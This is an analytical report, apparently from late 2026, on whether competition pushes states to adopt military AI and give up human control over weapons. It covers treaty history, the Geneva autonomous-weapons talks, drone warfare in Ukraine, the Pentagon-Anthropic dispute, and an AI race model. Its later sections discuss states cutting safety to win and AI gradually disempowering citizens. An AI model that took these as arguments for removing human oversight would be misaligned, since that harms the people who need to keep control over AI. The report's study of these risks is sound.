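Argentina and Brazil come closest to the two players in the game. Both built secret uranium enrichment plants under military rule, and neither could be sure what the other intended. After civilians returned to power in the 1980s, the presidents visited each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect nuclear facilities in both. This made cheating easier to detect, and the agreement has held. But the countries had settled their main dispute, over dams on the Paraná river, in 1979, so trust was already growing before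 the inspections began.

Libya was still far from building a bomb when it gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. Russia later invaded Ukraine, which had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. A government considering restraint may well conclude that a bomb would have prevented these attacks, though neither case proves it.

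The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a weapon that both had deployed. Their 1987 treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from each side watched. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. This counts against the strongest version of the compulsion claim. A defender of the claim can reply that both sides kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft, so they gave up less than the treaty suggests.

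### Leaving the landmine and cluster munitions treaties

More than 160 states joined the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines, but Russia, China and the United States did not. Five members that border Russia have now left, and Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area.

| State | Treaty | Gave formal notice | Withdrawal took effect |
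|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said in March 2025 that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Finland, which has a land border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, gave similar reasons. Lithuania's government argued that Russia was using cluster munitions in Ukraine and that Lithuania should not deny itself an effective means of defence.

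Swissinfo treats the landmine withdrawals as a setback for humanitarian disarmament. They are also clear evidence that states adapt to threats in advance, since Russia had not attacked any of the five withdrawing states. Under the landmine convention, a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends, so a government that thought it might need mines had to withdraw before a war began.

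From the start, these states had given up mines even though Russia never accepted the ban. They accepted the risk while an invasion seemed remote, but after 2022 they judged it to be greater. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the convention, so even a visible threat did not lead every state to leave. Its border is much shorter and lies in the thinly populated far north, which may make mines less useful there. Leaving the treaty also does not mean that a state has adopted mines.

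### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. The members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to review the treaty. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft of a binding protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower version that would finish by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but according to Jurist, that count includes states that were merely open to negotiating.

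Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of talks on AI weapons. It argued that existing humanitarian law covers them, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for such rules, describes how the draft text was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

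The final mandate requires a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether the instrument should be binding. The previous mandate, from 2023 and reprinted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, called only for "a set of elements of an instrument". The new wording is a small advance because the group now has to produce a whole text.

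Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are fair, but any one of the 128 members can still block the text from becoming law.

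Accounts differ on who is to blame. Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s reporting, says that diplomats accused Russia of stalling but thought the American delegates were seeking a compromise. It also lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement.

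Nine days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers report risks and incidents, that independent experts check them, and that AI stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" along these lines when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

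Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, and the announcement does not mention weapons. Read literally, his principle would cover them, but Britain has been reluctant in Geneva to accept binding rules. Like the Geneva talks, the G20 includes Russia, China and the United States and works by consensus, so any one of them could block the compact.

### Rivalry or the consensus rule

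One reading of the Geneva talks is that military rivalry kept states from agreeing to binding limits on autonomous weapons. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Russia and the United States both want a freer hand to develop these weapons. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* adds that the United States promised to dominate the field in its 2025 national security strategy. The states that resisted binding rules include several with large arms industries or dangerous neighbours, as this reading would predict.

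Ukraine is fighting for its survival with drones, yet Bot Mutiny lists it, along with China and Iran, among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. These states may not be giving up much, however. China's earlier proposals would have banned only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they were running, and few commanders would want a weapon like that.

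Løvold prefers to blame the consensus rule, which turned broad support for new law into a text with no settled legal force. The convention's previous review conference, in 2021, also failed after Russian and American opposition. Amnesty International UK compared that deadlock to the one that preceded the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. In both cases, willing governments left the consensus talks and wrote a treaty elsewhere in little more than a year. But in 1995 the convention's members did reach consensus on banning lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them widely. They probably agreed because armies had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy.

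The consensus rule allowed Russia to block negotiations in Geneva, but it does not explain why Russia wanted to. A majority vote would not have bound Russia or the United States to a treaty they rejected. Many of the 98 states are unlikely to build advanced autonomous weapons soon, so they would give up little by agreeing to a treaty. A treaty among them might still matter. The United States never joined the landmine ban, yet it almost entirely stopped laying anti-personnel mines after 1991, probably in part because of international disapproval. However, Finland and Poland joined the ban but left when they began to fear Russia, which was outside the treaty.

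Detection may prove harder than voting. Foreign observers could count battleships in a dockyard, and Argentine and Brazilian inspectors can measure uranium. But two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for a person to approve an attack, and a government could change that setting overnight. An inspector who found human approval switched on in peacetime would learn little about how the drone would work in a war.

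## How far armies have adopted autonomous AI, and why

The United States, Israel and Ukraine have all used AI in war to sort intelligence and suggest targets, and Ukraine and Russia use it to steer some of their drones over the last stretch of flight. In these uses, a person still chooses what to attack. As of late 2026, there is no good evidence that any army regularly uses AI weapons that pick out vehicles or people on a battlefield and attack them without further human action.

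| Use | Who fields it | Scale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting intelligence and suggesting targets | United States, Israel, Ukraine | Up to thousands of suggested targets a day | Mostly officials' own figures |
| Steering a drone to a target that a pilot chose | Ukraine, Russia | Many drones, but far fewer than pilots fly all the way | Soldiers, manufacturers and captured drones |
| Choosing and attacking missiles or radars | Several countries, for decades | Regular use in narrow tasks | Governments' and manufacturers' descriptions |
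| Choosing and attacking vehicles or people | No confirmed regular user | Trials and isolated claims | Claims by manufacturers and enemies |

### Software that suggests targets

The best-documented system is the American Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It finds objects in images and presents them to officers as possible targets. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official who said staff handled fewer than 100 targets a day before they had object-recognition software and 1,000 a day with it. The official said the figure rose to 5,000 after the Pentagon added Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

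In the 2026 air campaign against Iran, American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to War on the Rocks. Maven could apparently process up to 5,000 targets a day, some fifteen times as many, so its maximum speed does not show how much force it led to. Steckler adds that faster targeting did not bring strategic success.

Israel was using AI to help find targets in Gaza by May 2021. Aviv Kochavi, who led its armed forces until January 2023, said that analysts had once found about 50 targets a year there, and that a new system produced 100 a day during that month's fighting. In April 2024 Israeli journalists reported that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The army denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders cannot tell which account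 is right without access to the system.

None of these figures shows how many of the suggestions were wrong. Witnesses also told Congress in September 2026 that speed leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Jamming in Ukraine

Most of the drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are first-person-view drones, whose pilots steer by watching live video from an onboard camera. The video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio. A jammer can block these signals with noise on the same frequencies, and a drone that flies low or far away can also drop below the radio horizon. In both cases, the pilot may lose control just before the drone reaches its target.

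Terminal guidance is one way to keep a drone on course when its radio link fails. The pilot picks a target on the screen beforehand, and an onboard computer keeps steering towards it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for $300. Steckler cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although the strikes are still imprecise.

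A rough calculation shows why an army would pay for the module. Suppose a drone without it costs $700 and 15 per cent of such drones reach their targets. Getting one drone to its target then takes nearly seven flights and costs about $4,700 (700 ÷ 0.15). If a drone with the module costs $1,000 and 75 per cent reach their targets, the cost falls to about $1,300 (1,000 ÷ 0.75), and pilots save time because they need fewer than one and a half flights.

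The other, much simpler answer to jamming is to control the drone through a thin fibre-optic cable that trails back to the pilot, which radio noise cannot affect. Both armies fly such drones. The cable adds weight and can snag, but the pilot keeps control until the end of the flight. Both armies therefore had to respond to jamming, but they did not have to hand control to software.

Russia was ahead in using these cables. Its units were flying many fibre-optic drones in the Kursk region in the second half of 2024, and Ukraine was producing its own in large numbers in 2025. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst whom Steckler interviewed, says that senior Ukrainians at first resisted both first-person-view and fibre-optic drones because they seemed crude. They accepted them when the alternative was losing more territory. The delay of about a year was short, but similar to the fourteen months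 that Gustavus Adolphus's enemies took to use volley fire against him.

Both sides' drones have also used Jetson processors, small computers that the American company Nvidia makes for running AI models, though Russia has to get them through unofficial suppliers. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to approve a new uncrewed system, but approval can now take as little as two weeks. Ukraine can tolerate mistakes because the drones are cheap, and one soldier told Steckler that troops simply stop using anything that goes bad.

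### What still needs a pilot

Steckler finds that every uncrewed system in the war still needs at least one pilot, and many need a crew. The best object-recognition models that fit on a small onboard computer perform about 30 per cent worse than the laboratory versions. Both armies also try to fool the models with smoke, heat-masking cloaks, and inflatable or plywood decoys. Even without deception, the software has to distinguish a working tank from a destroyed one.

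Manufacturers have hoped that swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with each other, would reduce the need for pilots. In January 2026, the chief executive of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated", even though the company would gain from higher expectations. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which it probably would not have done if software could replace them. Much of this evidence is from 2025, however, and the share of drones with onboard guidance may have risen since.

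However, Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. An enemy's inferences from a captured drone are weaker evidence than a record of the drone's attacks, and a small number of such drones would not amount to adoption.

Some older weapons choose targets on their own, but in narrower tasks. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without a separate order for each. Israel's Harpy, which dates from about 1990, circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it. A machine can recognise a missile by its speed and a radar by its signal, but it can have trouble telling a soldier from a farmer because the two can look much alike.

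### What is known of China

American officials usually name China as the rival they must keep up with, but there is little public evidence of which AI systems its army regularly uses. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 AI-related contracts that Chinese military units and state arms companies awarded in 2020. The contracts show that the army was buying AI, but not that soldiers were using it.

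In September 2025 China paraded uncrewed aircraft and large underwater vehicles through Beijing. The parade is better evidence of what China wants others to see than of what its forces can do. Steckler cites reports that China trains soldiers to corrupt enemy data and exploit weaknesses in enemy algorithms. If so, its commanders take American AI seriously. China's clearest advantage is in manufacturing, since Chinese drones make up over 80 per cent of the world's commercial drone market. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders cannot observe its AI in combat as they can Ukraine's.

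### American adoption without a fight for survival

The United States has adopted drones much more slowly than Ukraine. It fought Iran in 2026, but no enemy threatened its survival. In 2023 the Pentagon started the Replicator Initiative, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) describes the plan as an effort "to keep pace with China". Steckler reports that Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones by its deadline of August 2025. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

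Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed its problems on procedure. Replicator had no budget of its own, so its money came through the armed services, which insisted on using their existing contracts and chose the aircraft by committee.

The Trump administration has since pushed harder for adoption. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force and required every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president directed the military and the national security agencies in June to adopt AI faster. Pentagon officials have also removed many internal rules that slowed adoption. War on the Rocks calls removing them necessary but not enough, because wide use also needs trained staff and infrastructure.

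Steckler, a former army aviation officer, explains why orders may not be enough to get autonomous drones adopted. Building on Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight groups and considers which of them a total war against an equally powerful enemy would remove.

| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Capable models need more power and computing than small drones can carry | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
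| Culture | The army paired Shadow drones with Apache helicopters until 2025, though units had begun leaving the drones behind | Resistance at first, then change |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices managed the purchase of the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for its munition | Much faster decisions |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the air force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Among the first to fall |
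| Industry | The United States depends on China for batteries, rare earth minerals and basic chips | Higher output, but shortages of parts persist |
| Testing | An uncrewed navy helicopter first flew in 2013 and got clearance for operations in 2019 | Faster, with some minimum of reliability |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis in Yemen put off installing an AI update | Still difficult, however urgent the need |
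| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s could wait an hour for permission to fire | Quicker approval, but commanders keep their authority |

Steckler concludes that total war would reduce most, but not all, of these barriers, and that it might then be too late to catch up. This forecast has some historical support. The American government set up a board to direct war production within weeks of Pearl Harbor. It also rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and engine trouble destroyed more of the aircraft than the enemy did.

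The comparison with Ukraine is harder to interpret because the two countries differ in more than the danger they face. Ukrainian factory workers earn roughly a tenth as much as American ones, and Ukrainian drones can use cheap Chinese parts that American rules bar from weapons. Even under the same threat, the United States would have trouble building drones at Ukrainian prices.

Drones are also a hard case, as Steckler acknowledges, and software such as Maven has spread more easily. The quickest American success with a drone was the LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that a small company reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. The company won a contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. When the Pentagon held a contest for more than $1 billion of drone contracts, a Ukrainian drone won the first round, though a pilot still controls it through a fibre-optic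 cable. Both cases fit emulation, since other armies had already shown that the weapons worked.

### Whether a supplier can withhold a use

Armies now buy some of their AI from companies whose customers are mostly civilian, which might give those companies a say in how armies use it. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best evidence so far. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

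Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

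On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the label. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received the label before. But the military could not stop using Claude immediately. It used the model in its strikes on Iran, which were under way by 28 February, and the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove it.

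Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. On 27 August a California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the other law. That designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover sabotage and deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

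On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear it.

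The two courts differed over how much control Anthropic has, and both made fair points. The California court found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, because the company cannot see directly how the military uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing the limits. The appeals court replied that Anthropic can change what Claude will do when it trains each new version, and that the military cannot keep using an old version forever.

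Anthropic saw Claude's unpredictability as a reason to keep the model out of autonomous weapons. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that this unpredictability also helped to justify treating the product as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that commanders face uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That worry is reasonable, but it is a better argument for changing suppliers than for barring contractors from using the product. Even the California court accepted that the Pentagon could buy from whomever it liked.

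Anthropic could therefore refuse to agree, but it probably could not prevent the use it objected to, because its competitors were willing to sell. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed Pentagon contracts without the limits Anthropic wanted, and some of their staff resigned over it. Google had left Maven after its employees protested in 2018, but the project continued without it, and in 2025 Google lifted its ban on AI for weapons. A company with a long lead over its competitors, or several companies refusing together, might have more success. The dispute is weaker evidence that the Pentagon was about to field an autonomous weapon, because the two sides were arguing over who should decide, not over a particular weapon.

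### Comparing the motives

Battlefield need is the best-documented motive. In Ukraine, jamming cut radio links, so soldiers and manufacturers looked for drones that could work without them. Some senior Ukrainians were reluctant and changed their minds under pressure, not out of enthusiasm for technology, which strengthens the evidence for this motive. Russia's use of fibre-optic drones also pushed Ukraine to adopt them.

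In the United States, the evidence that a rival's use of autonomous AI drives adoption comes mostly from officials' statements. Officials have justified programmes by pointing to China, although there is little public evidence of what China fields. They may sincerely foresee a dangerous rival, which would make this anticipatory adaptation, but the same argument helps to win money from Congress. Internal assessments written before the decisions would be better evidence of their motives than speeches.

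INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* argues that competition also makes armed forces less patient with careful evaluation. In May 2025, the Pentagon decided to cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent, which fits that argument. But the department was reducing its civilian staff generally that year, so competition may not have been the reason.

If the Ukrainian figures are even roughly right, guidance modules save money and pilots' time. These savings plausibly drove the decision to buy the modules, though this is an inference. So far the modules have made pilots more effective without reducing the demand for pilots.

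Industry has a financial interest in adoption. Venture capitalists put nearly $50 billion into defence technology in 2025, up from $7 billion a year a decade earlier, and some of the people who predict that AI will transform war also sell weapons. It is harder to show that their lobbying changed what armies bought. In the Anthropic dispute, the pressure came from the Pentagon, and the company resisted it.

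Apart from parades and official slogans, there is only weak evidence that armies adopt AI for prestige, and their attachment to more impressive weapons has sometimes slowed their adoption of cheap drones. In 2016 Michael Lundy, the general in charge of the US Army's aviation centre, argued against investing in more uncrewed aircraft. "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms," he said.

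## Whether competition would force states to give up human control

An army can use AI heavily and still have a person choose every target, as American officers did with Maven's suggestions in the war against Iran. Human control is people's power to decide on, supervise and stop a use of force. An army can require a person to approve each attack, let a weapon attack while someone watches and can stop it, or give people no role after they switch the weapon on. Rivalry has already pushed armies to adopt AI, most clearly in Ukraine. It is harder to tell whether rivalry will also push people out of these decisions, because there is no good evidence that any army regularly lets AI choose and attack vehicles or people.

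### The argument from speed

Suppose two armies have equally good weapons and software, but one of them requires a person to approve each attack. The other fires first and destroys some of its opponent's weapons before anyone has approved their use. After enough losses, the slower army drops the approval step too. The change gives neither army an advantage over the other, but an army can't safely restore human approval on its own.

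In 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned of a "military AI arms race" in an open letter (Sauer 2016, *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*). Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, treats speed as the way to win. In a speech in early 2026, he praised Elon Musk's advice to question every requirement, delete the dumb ones and "accelerate like hell", according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*.

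The argument that competition would force states to give up human control is strongest for a warship under missile attack. If its radar picks up missiles 25 kilometres away and they fly at 300 metres a second, the crew has about 83 seconds. At ten seconds per decision, the crew can approve eight shots. Against missiles that fly at 900 metres a second, it has 28 seconds and can approve two. A captain who expects more than two of the faster missiles has to let the computer fire.

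Elsewhere the argument depends on further conditions. The software has to choose targets well, because shooting quickly at the wrong thing helps the enemy. Human approval has to take up a large share of the time between finding a target and hitting it. The losing army also has to recognize that approval slowed it down, and have no better remedy. In Ukraine, for example, connecting drones to their pilots by fibre-optic cable countered jamming while keeping the pilots in control.

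A government might also give up control to make a threat more believable. The Lowy Institute article retells a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 had weapons that automatically fired on any Soviet ship crossing the line. A Soviet captain who knew this could not hope that the Americans would lose their nerve. But Horowitz doubts that the Americans could have convinced the Soviets that the weapons were there, and an accidental shot might have started a war.

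### Where seconds matter

Navies stopped requiring human approval for each shot in close air defence decades ago, with guns such as the Phalanx, so the view that competition forces states to give up human control is right about this task. The crew still decides when to switch the gun to automatic.

Most attacks are much slower than the last seconds of a drone's flight. Suppose it takes six hours to find and bomb a weapons store, including ten minutes for an officer to approve the strike. Skipping the approval would shorten the attack by less than 3 per cent (10 ÷ 360). But if a drone has 20 seconds before its target drives out of sight, a ten-second approval uses up half the time. We should therefore expect much more pressure to automate the end of a drone's flight than the planning of a campaign.

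Supporters of the speed argument can reply that delays add up when there are thousands of targets. Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets a day. Spending ten minutes approving each one would take 833 hours, or about 104 officers working eight-hour shifts. A large army has enough officers to do that. The more likely danger is that commanders cut the ten minutes to ten seconds, which would keep a person in the process but leave that person with little control.

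Nuclear command is a hard case for the argument that the need for speed would force states to give up human control. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and leaders on both sides feared losing their weapons before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed, but by most accounts it still left the launch to officers in a bunker. Submarines reduced the need for haste because they could survive an attack and retaliate later. Waiting could also prevent a launch in response to a false alarm. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false.

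### Whether cheap prediction makes people more valuable

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) argue that AI will make armies depend more on people. They separate prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which decides how much outcomes matter. Software might predict that a shape in a photograph is a tank, but someone still has to judge how much danger to civilians would be acceptable to destroy it. As prediction gets easier, armies will make more predictions and need more judgments to go with them.

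How far an army can automate a task depends, in their account, on its data and on how clearly someone can define its goals.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines do well, as in logistics | Machines are risky, as in choosing targets |
| Difficult judgments | People and machines work together, as in intelligence | People do better, as in strategy and command |

War mostly involves poor data and hard judgments. An enemy can make both worse by feeding an AI system false data or by changing tactics so that the system's predictions no longer apply. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) therefore expect AI to make wars more confused and controversial. Ukraine's continuing need for drone pilots fits their view so far.

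They allow for an important exception when commanders can define in advance exactly when a weapon should fire, because one judgment can then cover many attacks. The captain who switches on an automatic gun makes this kind of judgment, and a government under pressure would look for more tasks that can be handled this way.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument also assumes that only people can supply judgment. They wrote when machine learning mostly meant recognising images and patterns, and they said it had not progressed towards automating the human mind. The language models of 2026 can interpret vague instructions, weigh conflicting aims and carry out long tasks. Better machine prediction does little to make human judgment more valuable if machines can supply the judgment too. People would still have to decide what a war is for, but they would have far less to do than Goldfarb and Lindsay expected.

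Armies have a selfish reason to keep people in control of unreliable weapons. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which relied heavily on automation, mistook a British and an American jet for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. This reason for caution is likely to weaken as software improves, and a state that is losing a war may accept a risk of accidents that a more secure state would not. Human supervision is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, since the Patriots had human operators.

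### Dafoe's conditions applied to autonomous AI

Allan Dafoe, who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that if technology merely opens a door, as the saying goes, "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His theory requires that states differ in technology or organisation, that these differences affect who wins, and that the advantage lasts and spreads.

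States use AI in different ways, but so far they hardly differ in whether they let it attack people without human approval. Competition therefore cannot yet favour either approach. A difference could appear quickly, though, if one army changed a setting in software it already had.

It is also unclear whether dropping human approval would win wars. Doing so helps in air defence, but no war has tested it more widely, and Maven's speed did not bring strategic success against Iran. Military competition is also milder than it used to be, but Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the fear of falling behind an adversary still motivates governments to reform. That fear could make a government give up human control before anyone has shown that doing so works, which would be anticipatory adaptation to a mistaken forecast.

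A state's advantage from autonomy might not last. Rivals would probably acquire the technology quickly, since software is easier to steal or copy than a shipyard, and they can use decoys to defeat it. A government could also restore human approval after a war, at least while it still had people trained to give it. If it had dismissed them, a change made for one emergency could become permanent.

So far, then, autonomous AI meets Dafoe's conditions well in air defence and only partly elsewhere. This could change within a single war.

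### States that need their people less

People could also lose control of a state even if a human makes every decision to fire a weapon. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states have served their people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. They expect competition with other states to push governments to replace people with AI in defence, the economy and administration. If AI companies then provide most of the tax revenue and machines do most of the policing and fighting, a government will lose less by ignoring its citizens.

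This reverses the pattern Charles Tilly described in early modern Europe, where war forced rulers to bargain with subjects whose money they needed. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes. They add that soldiers and police can refuse orders or let a government fall, and that AI might remove this check.

Autonomous forces should interest rulers who fear their own armies. Charles VI of France, when he restricted archery, and Saddam Hussein, for much of his war with Iran, sacrificed military strength for safety at home. An obedient autonomous force would offer both, although the ruler would then depend on whoever could alter its software. Fear of a coup has usually slowed military reform, but it could speed up the adoption of autonomous forces.

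*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and has remained a democracy, although its democratic institutions were already strong by then. The argument is more convincing about what governments will be tempted to do than about whether citizens who can still vote will let them.

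### What the rival theories predict

If Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is right, militaries will give up human control sooner in some units and uses than in others. Horowitz wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a single weapon, so an army may find one use easy to adopt and another very hard. Guidance software for small drones is cheap, but an army that lets it control attacks has to change how it trains, tests and commands. New drone units are likely to make these changes sooner than old air forces, even within one country.

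If governments want AI mainly for prestige, they would probably advertise autonomy more than they use it. A parade of supposedly autonomous aircraft that still need pilots would fit this theory, and a secret programme to remove pilots would count against it. President Trump has said he is creating an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, according to the Lowy Institute article.

Theories based on domestic politics predict resistance from people who would lose power, such as officers whose rank depends on commanding others. States would then keep requiring human approval longest where officers are influential and no enemy is close. The US Navy resisted continuous-aim gunnery, a much smaller change, until the president intervened.

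### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the temptation to cut safety in order to win. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, here between 0 and 1, and chooses a safety level, s, in the same range. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

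Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of a safe victory. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. It will therefore cut its safety and win if:

s − Δ > s(1 − e), so s > Δ/e

The leader can sustain a safety level of at most Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, it falls to 40 per cent.

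If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, n teams settle on a safety level of 1/(ne), or 1 if that is lower. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows capabilities | Everybody knows capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The race becomes more dangerous when there are more rivals, when they are more hostile to one another, and when they know how far along the others are, because a team that knows it is close behind can see that it could win by cutting safety slightly. Inspections under an arms agreement are still valuable, because they reveal whether a rival has kept its promise.

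If we treat human approval as a safety measure, the model shows how states could give it up even though all of them fear the result. But the model describes a single winner-take-all race, whereas armies compete over many years, and an unreliable weapon mostly hurts people near it, including its owner's troops. The model is therefore a better guide to a race for an AI that would give one state lasting dominance than to decisions about drones.

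### What the public and officers would accept

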